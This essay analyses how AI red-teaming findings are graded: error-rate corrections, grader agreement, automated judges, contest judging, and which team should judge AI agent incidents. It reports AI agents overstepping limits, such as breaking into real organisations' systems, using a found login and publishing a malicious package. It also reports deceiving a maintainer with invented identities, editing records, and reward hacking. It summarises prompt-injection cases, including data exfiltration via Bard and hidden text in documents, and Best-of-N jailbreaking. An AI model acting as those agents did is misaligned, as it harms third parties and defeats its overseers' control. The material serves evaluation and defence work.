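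Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies to forbidden questions, many of which were disguised by one of 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a common automatic method scored the replies 0.48 higher on average than the people did, because it counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The StrongREJECT grader gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two scores, for how specific and how convincing the reply is. Its scores averaged only about 0.01 above the human ones. The jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to make models less capable, so a model that had stopped refusing often gave replies of little use.

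Comparisons with rival attacks can also favour the tester's own. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an established one, but the new method had 392 attempts at each question and the old one had a single attempt. Such errors need not come from self-interest, since poor measurement exaggerates results whoever does it. But an inventor whose attack appears to work has little reason to look for a stricter test.

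An outsider is more likely to underrate a finding, such as the courteous email in case B, where hidden text leaks an order history, or a reply about disordered eating that only an expert would mark down. A missing line of conversation can also affect the grade, since "yes, take them all at once" is harmless if the user asked about parcels but dangerous if they asked about pills.

The tester's knowledge therefore helps her recognise the hijacking in case B but makes it harder for her to apply the policy, which exists for customers. A customer who reads "a bit silly" doesn't know what she was hoping for. The shop should take the facts from her, including the whole conversation, and ask someone else to judge them under the policy.

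### What grading errors do to a success rate

Even a grader with no stake in the result makes mistakes, and when real breaches are rare the mistakes can outnumber them. Let s be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real breaches that the grader catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of harmless outputs that the grader flags. Then:

observed success rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR

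Suppose the shop's testers collect 1,000 transcripts and 5% contain a real breach. The grader catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of harmless transcripts, so it flags 45 of the 50 real breaches and 95 of the 950 harmless transcripts. The shop reports 140 breaches, or 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flags are false.

If the shop knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards:

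s = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR) = (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, along with a confidence interval, for results that a language model has graded. To estimate the error rates, the shop needs a calibration set of transcripts that people have labelled and the model has graded.

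A small calibration set estimates FPR too imprecisely to be much use here. If the grader flags 10 of 100 harmless transcripts, its true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%, and at the top of that range the corrected success rate falls below zero. Even with 1,000 harmless transcripts, 100 false flags and exact values for the other figures, the corrected rate would lie between about 3% and 7%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the formula then divides by a small number. The correction also assumes that TPR is higher than FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If the two were equal, the grader would flag the same share of transcripts however the assistant behaved.

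The shop can't safely reuse the error rates when it changes its model, either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The judge reports failure rates of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. For instance, it would report 46% for the first system if it caught 76% of the breaches and wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless outputs. It would report 60% for the second if it caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30%. The paper recommends reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack.

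*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the shop's case, precision is 45 out of 140, or 32%, which gives a corrected rate of 4.5%. This is slightly low because it ignores the five breaches the grader missed. The correction can be far off if the precision was measured on data with a different share of harmful outputs. On a test set in which half the outputs are harmful, the same grader would have a precision of 90%, and using that figure would lower the shop's 14% only to 12.6%.

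### How often people agree

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, but people disagree as well. The usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's kappa. It compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance if each kept flagging the same share of transcripts:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two graders read 100 transcripts. Both flag 20, both clear 60, and each flags 10 that the other clears, so they agree on 80%. Each has flagged 30% and cleared 70%, so by chance they would both flag 9% and both clear 49%, agreeing on 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is usually labelled "moderate" agreement.

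People who share a written policy can agree more closely. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three people labelled replies from nine sets under a published safety policy. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two graders, averaged 0.79 but ranged from 0.48 to 1.0, depending on which attack produced the replies. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity graded 279 conversations for policy violations and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73.

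The CourtGuard figures also show why kappa can mislead when quoted alone. In one set, all the graders agreed on 92% of replies but kappa was only 0.53, presumably because nearly every reply had the same label, which made chance agreement high. In another, all the graders agreed on 64% of replies and kappa was 0.48. The two sets look almost equally unreliable by kappa, but most people would much rather rely on the first.

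Many disagreements are small. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that people who rated harm on a scale usually differed by one step, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". A one-step difference hardly affects an average score, but it can determine whether a finding counts as a breach if the organisation sets its threshold between those two steps.

Agreement isn't accuracy, though. Two former hackers could both pass the same bad advice about eating disorders and have a kappa of 1.

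### How well models grade

Most large tests use a language model as the grader because human graders are slow and expensive. Gao compared four automated judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 replies. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were small general models given a short grading instruction. The last column of the table is calculated from Gao's other figures.

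| Grader | Harmful replies caught | Flags that were right | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

An organisation that used the smallest model as its grader could report a 3% success rate for attacks that worked nearly half the time. Gao didn't tune the instructions and tested no leading commercial model, so better graders surely exist. But the table shows the risk of choosing a grader because it is cheap.

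Other studies used different judges and found the same sensitivity. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and ran eight evaluators on identical outputs. The choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked safer. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of the output could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), pairs of automated judges had kappas as low as 0.47, but the trends they showed over many samples were generally consistent. An automated judge may therefore be good enough for tracking whether the shop's assistant is improving, but still be unreliable for deciding whether a particular reply broke the rules.

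*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion about automated judges. It collected 6,642 human labels on replies to attacks and found that four established judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample. However, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most obvious refusals, which are easy to grade, so the result describes hard cases. The paper also gives contradictory figures for how many of the replies were harmful, so its general pattern is more reliable than its exact percentages.

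### When the attacker learns from the judge

In many automated testing systems, the attacker and the judge are different programs, but the attacker uses the judge's score to revise its prompt and try again. Separating the two programs therefore may not solve the problem of self-grading.

Testing and grading are less separate than they look in *ATTCK-R*, because the same judge guides the attacker and decides whether the attack finally succeeded. Any error in the judge therefore affects the result twice. An attacker that gets credit for whatever the judge flags will drift towards eliciting replies that the judge wrongly flags. Because of this risk, the researchers tested three judges on their 279 hand-graded conversations and used the best one. It scored 86% on F1, which combines the share of breaches caught with the share of flags that are right. The other two scored 66% and 62%.

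Repeated attempts do similar damage without any learning. An attack called Best-of-N asks a question in many slightly altered forms, up to 10,000 times in the experiments for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and keeps the reply that the judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a perfectly safe assistant would usually appear unsafe. In one comparison in the paper, Best-of-N looked like the most effective attack before the researchers corrected for precision and the least effective afterwards. They suggest collecting several flagged replies to each question instead of stopping at the first.

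A second judge helps less than one would hope. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the last one usually was too, and on some questions the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. The attacker can also miss the same things as the judge. If neither model can recognise that a friendly Spanish phrase is an insult in one region, the attacker won't try to elicit it, the judge won't flag it when it appears, and the shop's report will show no failures. Somebody who knows the dialect has to read some of the transcripts, including ones the judge cleared.

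### Blind grading and a written standard

An organisation that uses human graders can correct for both the tester's optimism and an outsider's lack of context by showing graders the evidence but not one another's verdicts. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, is a good example. Two experts each saw the instruction, the interaction history, the screenshot and the safety rules, but not which model had acted or the verdicts of the automated grader and the other expert. They marked uncertain cases, and a third expert adjudicated. On 198 outputs, 40 of them chosen because they were borderline, the 95% interval for the experts' agreement (kappa) before adjudication was 0.69 to 0.85.

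The shop didn't have the resources to grade everything twice. It could regrade every flagged transcript, but this would catch only false alarms. In the earlier example, the 860 cleared transcripts include five real breaches, so a random check of 100 would on average find fewer than one. The shop could better measure what its graders miss by slipping some known breaches into the transcripts they grade.

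Graders also need to use the same criteria. Souly and colleagues score a reply by how useful it would be to someone with bad intentions, so a garbled bomb recipe gets close to zero. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions would fail. Either rule is defensible. A company worried about its reputation might prefer to count attempts, while a government worried about bombs might not care about recipes that don't work. An organisation that hasn't chosen a rule can't say what its success rate means. *What Counts as Attack Success?* found that researchers often take their criteria from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating them.

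*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Scale, argues that red teaming research should prioritise tests against clear product safety specifications over tests for abstract social biases or ethical principles. Reliability is a good reason to agree, because "the assistant must not call a customer stupid" will produce fewer disputes than "the assistant must be respectful". Specifications also help testers choose prompts. In one jailbreak study, attacks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against two OpenAI models, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* checked the ten underlying requests against OpenAI's policy and found that answering only one of them would clearly break it.

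However, a clear rule can still be a bad one. The same paper gives the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". Every grader could apply that rule perfectly, but it would serve no purpose. If the shop tested only what it could specify clearly, it would also fail to test how the grieving customer is treated, which is harder to write rules for and may matter more. The shop should probably test the clear rules first and keep trying to write better ones for the rest.

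Graders need someone to appeal to. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models how individual graders decide, and distinguishes those who misread the instructions from those who faced an unclear policy or disagreed with it. A third grader can correct a misreading. If the policy doesn't say whether "a bit silly" is abuse, a majority vote only hides the gap, so the policy's owner should decide the case and change the wording. The graders then have to recheck earlier findings that depended on the old wording. A grader who thinks the rule is wrong can tell the owner, but should apply it in the meantime.

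### Judging 200 reports at DEF CON

A public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024 tested much of this. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. A flaw meant behaviour outside the intent and scope stated in OLMo's documentation. The judges, who came from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, assessed whether each flaw was significant, supported by the evidence and contrary to the documentation.

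Judges graded the participants' findings. Participants had to argue their case, and the system logged every prompt and reply, so they couldn't show the judges only the failures. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. To save time, the judges fully reviewed only the reports that passed quicker checks, and sent most back at the first stage. Volunteers acted as ombudspeople, taking the participants' side and helping them improve rejected reports. This was a useful counterweight, because the judges were ruling on their own organisations' work.

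The rewards changed what people submitted. Many participants sent in single prompts that had produced something harmful, while the judges wanted evidence that the model failed systematically. On the first day, the judges introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt and kept $500 for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, so by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges refused to accept single prompts as enough evidence, and again when he lost the $50 payments he had come to rely on for jailbreaks. But he learned to build a fuller case and won $2,350. A contest can perhaps change its rules at short notice, but an organisation that did so halfway through a test could not compare the results from the two halves.

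Some submissions were hard to judge even with good evidence, because whether a reply was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, or on the country. The judges consulted experts, including lawyers. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation unable to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. The judges did something similar after a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. They accepted the flaw and changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. This warned users but presumably did not improve the model's answers to legal questions.

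### What reproduction settles

Security findings seem to need less of this, because a second person can repeat the attack and see whether it works. Contest organisers have long relied on this. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), a contest in which teams attacked each other's software, a reference program judged the bug reports automatically. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a prompt injection contest whose first prize of $8,000 gave competitors a reason to exaggerate. The test environment made exaggeration difficult by checking whether the AI agent had carried out both the user's task and the attacker's. Human judges ruled only on appeals.

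Model graders also seem to do better with concrete boundaries. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 samples of work by AI coding agents. Models agreed strongly with the human labellers about whether an agent had broken the rules on reading files, damaging its environment or using up resources. The models did worse at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracing its actions through a long log.

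An automatic check of this kind has a false positive rate close to zero, so it seldom inflates the success rate, but it can miss many successful attacks. If the shop's program searches outgoing email for order numbers, it will miss any that the assistant puts in a web link, though the tester who planted the attack might notice them. This is a reason to let her challenge a negative result, as competitors could in the prompt-injection contest.

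Reproducing a finding also takes work. According to *BountyBench* (2025), reports to ordinary bug bounties are often unclear or incomplete, and sorting one out can take weeks or months of messages. At the shop, a colleague should try to repeat case B from the tester's notes. If the order history reaches the outside address again, that confirms the leak, however enthusiastic the tester was about finding it.

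Rating a finding's severity takes judgement, because the rating depends on guesses about who would try the attack and how often it would work. Counting findings takes judgement too. The organisers of *Build It, Break It, Fix It* had to decide by hand whether a fix dealt with one defect or several, and found this the most time-consuming part of their job. If an attack using hidden text works in five suppliers' documents, a tester who is paid per finding will report five vulnerabilities, while the engineer fixing them may see only one.

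## Which team should judge the actions of AI agents?

Suppose the shop asks its assistant to get 40 late orders delivered by Friday, but the supplier's booking system doesn't allow it to move them up the queue. The assistant searches the shop's files, finds a supplier employee's login, and uses it to put the shop's parcels ahead of everyone else's. All its messages are polite. The shop didn't ask it to break into the system, and nobody had hidden instructions in a document.

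A policy grader who reads the messages finds no violation, because the content policy covers only what the assistant says. A security tester first looks for an attacker, and this case has none. She would probably report that someone had left a login in a shared folder, and the shop would delete it. That fix is worth making, but neither evaluator has recorded that the assistant was willing to use the login, and it may use another if it finds one.

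HackerOne sells both kinds of testing, and its guide *AI Safety vs. AI Security* has the same gap. The guide describes safety tests for harmful content and security tests for bad actors. The parcels case involves no harmful content, and it involves a bad actor only if the assistant counts as one.

The harm can also depend on facts that don't appear in the transcript. An agent that breaks into a practice server has done its job, but the same commands may be a crime if the server belongs to a stranger.

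### Google Bard and the stolen email

In September 2023, Google let its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) read a user's Gmail and documents. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) describes how Carta and another security researcher, Justin Gardner, got Bard to send the text of an email from an inbox to a server they controlled. They did this as part of a bug-hunting event organised by Google, which paid $20,000 for the finding.

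Bard accurately copied an email it had permission to read, but the text reached a stranger. A policy grader would have passed the output and a security tester would have called it a vulnerability, as in case B, where hidden text leaks a customer's order history.

She would still want to know who gave the instruction. The prompt that Carta published is worded as the user's own request, so a real attacker would need another way to get it to Bard. *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated one. Its author put instructions in a shared Google document, and Bard followed them when it read the document. That attack took the user's conversation with Bard, not an email, but together the two demonstrations make the danger to a user's email clear.

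Google confirmed a fix for the shared-document attack a month after receiving the report. Embrace The Red couldn't tell exactly what had changed, but suspected a new filter. Willison, in *Hacking Google Bard*, thought such attacks were inevitable when a system combines private data with untrusted input. If so, a lasting fix has to come from the people who decide what Bard can read and where it can send data, and a policy team could do little about it.

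The usual division of work copes well with this case, because an outsider wanted the data and used the system to get it.

### The AISI test

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, using seven models in 122 runs. To measure everything the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

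In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse outcomes.

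A policy grader's ruling would depend on how much she could see. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces a comment posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the code and found no malware. Programmers write such comments every day, so the grader would recognise the deceit only if she knew that the same agent ran both accounts. To rule it a violation, she would also need a rule against posing as someone else. The malicious code would not be enough to show a violation either, since AISI had set the agents a hacking challenge.

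A security tester's ruling would depend on whose system she was protecting. If it was AISI's, she would find that no one had crossed a boundary, because the agents never tried to break out of their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and AISI had allowed them to use the internet. If it was the maintainer's, she would treat the agent as the attacker, but she would have no vulnerability in the project to report because the attack failed. Both evaluators could follow their instructions properly and file nothing, even though this was the clearest real-world example of the risks of autonomy and deception that AISI had seen.

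Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, included an out-of-scope action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Neither the number of these runs nor the number of actions gives a reliable failure rate. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and public messages for others working on the challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort.

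AISI accepts part of the blame. Some of its prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, and it had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people. It also had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test, and learned of the incident when its security team noticed unusual traffic. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing filters. The set-up did make the attacks possible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agents behaved this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

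Different people are therefore responsible for the repairs. AISI is tightening its network controls and adding live monitoring, which is security work, but only the models' developers can train them not to deceive a maintainer. AISI says it is analysing the incident from both a cybersecurity and an alignment perspective. Alignment analysis is outside both policy evaluation and security evaluation as most organisations define them.

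### Irregular's open test environment

AISI meant its agents to have internet access, but in the incidents at Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that builds test environments for AI developers, the access was a mistake. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all said their models had reached the internet from Irregular's environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that engineers had given a target company a fictional name that turned out to match a real domain.

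Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts had stated that Claude had no internet access. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that the review had missed, and reported what happened when researchers reran parts of the first three with different evidence.

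| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached a production database | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise | Attacked significantly less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised it |
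| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation | Stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided that the internet was a replica, then realised its mistake and stopped | Usually continued the attack |

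The test set-up failed because somebody left open a connection that was meant to be closed, and nobody checked. A security tester could have found it in an afternoon, but nobody asked one to examine the test environment. If the connection had been closed, the incident would not have happened, however badly the models were inclined to behave.

Irregular concludes that the incident with the shared name reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most advanced models could have exploited it. That is a fair point about capability, but it is less convincing about conduct. When Anthropic later gave several models the same misconfigured exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Since the exercise was the same, the difference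 came from the models. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure because, in its replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

In a July post, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said they were both, and acknowledged that the July post had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic should have judged the environment and the model separately from the start, because a reader of the July post could reasonably have concluded that closing the connection would be enough.

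A policy grader might have made the same mistake after reading a transcript in which the model was told to attack a target and kept saying that the target was simulated. New monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A person might be harder to fool, but she would still need the network records to be sure whether the target was real.

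The security ruling is simpler. Three organisations had suffered unauthorised access, partly because of their own weak passwords and exposed pages, which they would have to fix. Irregular and Anthropic had to fix the environment. A column in SC Media warns against confusing this open connection with an earlier incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through an unknown software flaw. It recommends that testers keep a dated record of the environment and network access for every run, so that customers can check later whether a fault affected their own tests. Some of Irregular's critics want more than these records. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company did not say how many incidents there had been.

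The people who trained the models were the right ones to judge their conduct. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could score well on by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's reasoning, but flawed training exercises are a plausible contributor, and neither a policy grader nor a security tester would normally see those exercises.

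### Giving the policy team whole interactions

An organisation could respond by asking its policy graders to judge everything an agent does. Google already includes harmful interactions in its content team's remit. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic moved in a similar direction on 13 November 2026, when it published a paper that recommended judging complete conversations and failing a model that responds inappropriately at any point. Kumari gives the example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative, using questions that each look innocent on their own.

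This would improve policy evaluation, but in the romance scam the user is the one with bad intentions, and the conversation contains the evidence. A grader could read all of Mythos 5's output, however, and still not know who owned the servers.

A grader would also have trouble finding the transcripts that show incidents. Anthropic's first three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, so a grader who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of those six.

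Policy specialists could still write the rules for agents, such as never posing as a person or using a login that nobody provided. Anthropic's published case studies of simulated deployments suggest others, including rules against altering records and hiding changes to code.

### Sending agent failures to a safety channel

Another response is to send these failures to researchers who study how models behave. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty already does something similar for outside reports of hijacked agents. AI companies have also been adding to their internal arrangements. Kumari reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to disable the monitoring.

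In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

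A safety channel is useful because it puts findings in front of people who can change how a company trains its models. But somebody has to recognise a finding before sending it, and at AISI the security team did this. The channel also needs a definition of what belongs in it, because an evaluator looking for covert disloyalty could clear Opus 4.7, which openly attacked a real company to complete its assigned task.

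### A ruling on unauthorised conduct

The third response is to add a category, unauthorised conduct, to the ruling. It would cover findings in which an agent, with no attacker directing it, took a harmful action that its owner or user had not authorised and that the agent had reason to avoid. No AI company appears to use exactly this category, but people have begun to name the behaviour it would cover. Schneier (2026) calls it "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Anthropic's assessment uses the narrower terms "recklessness", for a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a task, and "biased reasoning", for reading the evidence in whatever way permits the next step.

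A security tester might object that the assistant that borrowed a login resembles an insider, an existing category for employees who misuse legitimate access. Irregular agrees that most organisations' threat models include insiders, but says that AI models have different patterns of normal activity and that existing tools are poor at protecting third parties from them. Treating the assistant as an insider would get the incident onto the security team's list. It would also encourage the team to restrict access, its usual remedy, which would leave the assistant just as disposed to use the next login it found.

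It is harder to say what "unauthorised" means when nobody has set a limit, and one could argue that an agent can't exceed limits that don't exist. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they were prohibited from doing. Anthropic's prompts in the Irregular tests did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic's July post suggests an answer when it says that a human participant who went to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise. That is a sensible standard, though evaluators will disagree about what a reasonable participant would have noticed.

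The teams will disagree less if the organisation writes the limits down first. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions instead of claims. If an agent is told that it has no internet access and then finds a connection, it learns only that the prompt was wrong, whereas an instruction not to use the internet would still apply.

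The extra category doesn't require a third team. In the parcels case, a security tester can establish whose login the assistant used and what it accessed. A policy grader can then decide whether a request for delivery by Friday gave the assistant any reason to think it was allowed to sign in as someone else. The shop should delete the login, tell the supplier and record separately that its own staff had left the login in a shared folder. If the shop bought the model from a developer, it probably can't retrain the model, but it can send the developer the log and limit what the assistant can open.

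## What separation costs, and whom the testers answer to

The parcels case needs facts from a security tester and a ruling from a policy grader. If the two share an office, they can settle it by talking. If they belong to separate teams, the tester has to write up the facts, the grader has to make time to read them, and their managers may have to agree on whose job it is.

### The price of a second team

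Every finding that needs both judgements has to pass from one team to the other, and evidence can be lost in the process. In case C, hidden text in a supplier's document triggers an abusive email. The policy testers save the email and send it to the security team, which asks a week later for the document and the log. By then the developer has updated the model and the attack no longer works when tried, so nobody can tell whether the update removed the weakness or only made the attack succeed less often.

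Both teams also need a test copy of the assistant, its logs, the list of permissions and a way to run thousands of prompts. The shop can pay for these twice, or share them and have one team wait for the other. Access also creates a security risk, because an attacker could steal any account that can open order histories. Developers of advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to give evaluators deep access, including to versions of a model with few safeguards where appropriate, and to guard against the security risks this creates.

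Probably the worst effect of separation is that each team can leave a problem to the other. Suppose the assistant puts "Your pregnancy test has shipped" in the subject line of an email, where anyone who glances at the customer's phone can read it. The policy team closes the report because it considers privacy a security matter. The security team closes it because the email went to the right customer and nobody crossed a security boundary. The shop could prevent much of this with a rule that whoever finds a problem stays responsible for it until someone on the other team accepts it in writing.

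Small organisations have the most trouble staffing separate teams. If four testers are split into two pairs, and each person is independently away one working day in ten, all four are at work on about 66% of days (0.9⁴). On the other third, at least one pair is short, and a policy grader who wants a blind second grade may have no teammate to ask. A single team of four would have at least two people at work on 99.6% of days. The grader could ask somebody from the other pair, but the teams would then no longer be quite separate.

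Nobody appears to have measured the drawbacks of separating the two kinds of evaluation in organisations that test AI, but there is some evidence on how testers work with each other and with their managers.

### Seventeen testers in China

For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li of Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They found the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and asked them to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Only two were women. The group included in-house testers, contractors, university researchers and an outside expert on risk management. Their teams ranged from four people to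 about 50.

The participants disagreed about what red teaming is. A contractor described it as "simulating adversarial hackers" to find flaws in networks and systems. The risk expert, who tested a chatbot for a government, compared it to content moderation. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. The contractor was describing security evaluation, while the risk expert was describing policy evaluation.

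Dividing the work could also narrow it. A tester at a social media company worked in a group of four, each monitoring a different set of keywords. The group met to coordinate, but he said its discussions never went beyond the assigned words. Such a group can miss an insult that isn't on anybody's list, even if everyone does their share properly.

In several organisations, the same people attacked a system and worked out how to defend it. One in-house tester designed the attacks, ran them, wrote the report and suggested improvements. Combining attack and defence affects a tester's independence, because someone who will have to repair whatever she finds has a reason to prefer small problems. It is different from combining policy and security evaluation, since a team that does both attack and defence could still test only for slurs.

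One contractor who tested weather-prediction software said his team fabricated a weather disaster, and the leadership at first thought the result might attract attention on social media. The testers also got in through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. Eventually, furious leaders ordered them to stop the attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said, referring to the defenders. Another contractor said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the defenders should win, because it would save trouble later.

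Ren, Cheon and Li attribute much of this resistance to timing. Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release, when a serious finding means expensive rework. Testers also tended to have little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually gave the testing of AI-generated pornography to women, because men had found it distressing and either moved or left. This should worry anyone setting up a separate policy team, which could also be given the work that nobody with influence wants to do.

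A sample this small can show that something happens, but not how often. Two of the 17 described pressure to let the defenders win. Even if the researchers had chosen the 17 at random, the true share of testers in China who would describe such pressure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 36%. They did not, and people who recruit their acquaintances tend to recruit people with similar jobs. China's rules on online content may also make keyword lists more common there than elsewhere.

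The paper gives the testers' side of these disputes but not the leaders', and a junior tester may not know why a test ended. If real forecasts depended on the sensors the weather team paused, stopping the attack was reasonable, whichever side the leaders wanted to win. The researchers also didn't compare separate policy and security teams with joint ones, so their findings can't show which arrangement works better.

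### Who can stop a test

The weather case suggests that testers' independence from the team that ships the product may matter more than any division among the testers. Nobody in the study argues this explicitly. But splitting the contractor's team into policy testers and security testers would not have helped him, because the same leaders could have stopped both.

An organisation can recover more easily from misclassifying a finding than from never recording it. For example, one shop might have separate policy and security teams that both answer to a product director whose bonus depends on launching in March, while another has a single team that answers to the finance director. If testers at each shop discover in February that the assistant leaks order histories, the first shop's director can end the test early or leave the finding out of the launch report, and the board may never hear about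 it. The second shop's team may mistakenly classify the leak as a policy breach, but the record still exists and somebody can correct the classification later.

That is a good reason to put independence first, and changing who the testers answer to also takes few resources. But independence won't help a former hacker recognise bad advice about eating disorders, and an independent joint team can still spend all its time on exploits. Testers also need independence from the head of the company. One participant in *Organization Matters*, an engineer at an e-commerce company, said that the company didn't want to be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". Testers at such a company would gain very little from reporting directly to its head.

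People also disagree about how far testers should be from developers. One participant thought that red teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model became less creative, because they looked for flaws where the training suggested they would be. The risk expert's manager told him to use his imagination, reasoning that engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. It was worth checking whether they had, and a tester who didn't report to that manager might have done so.

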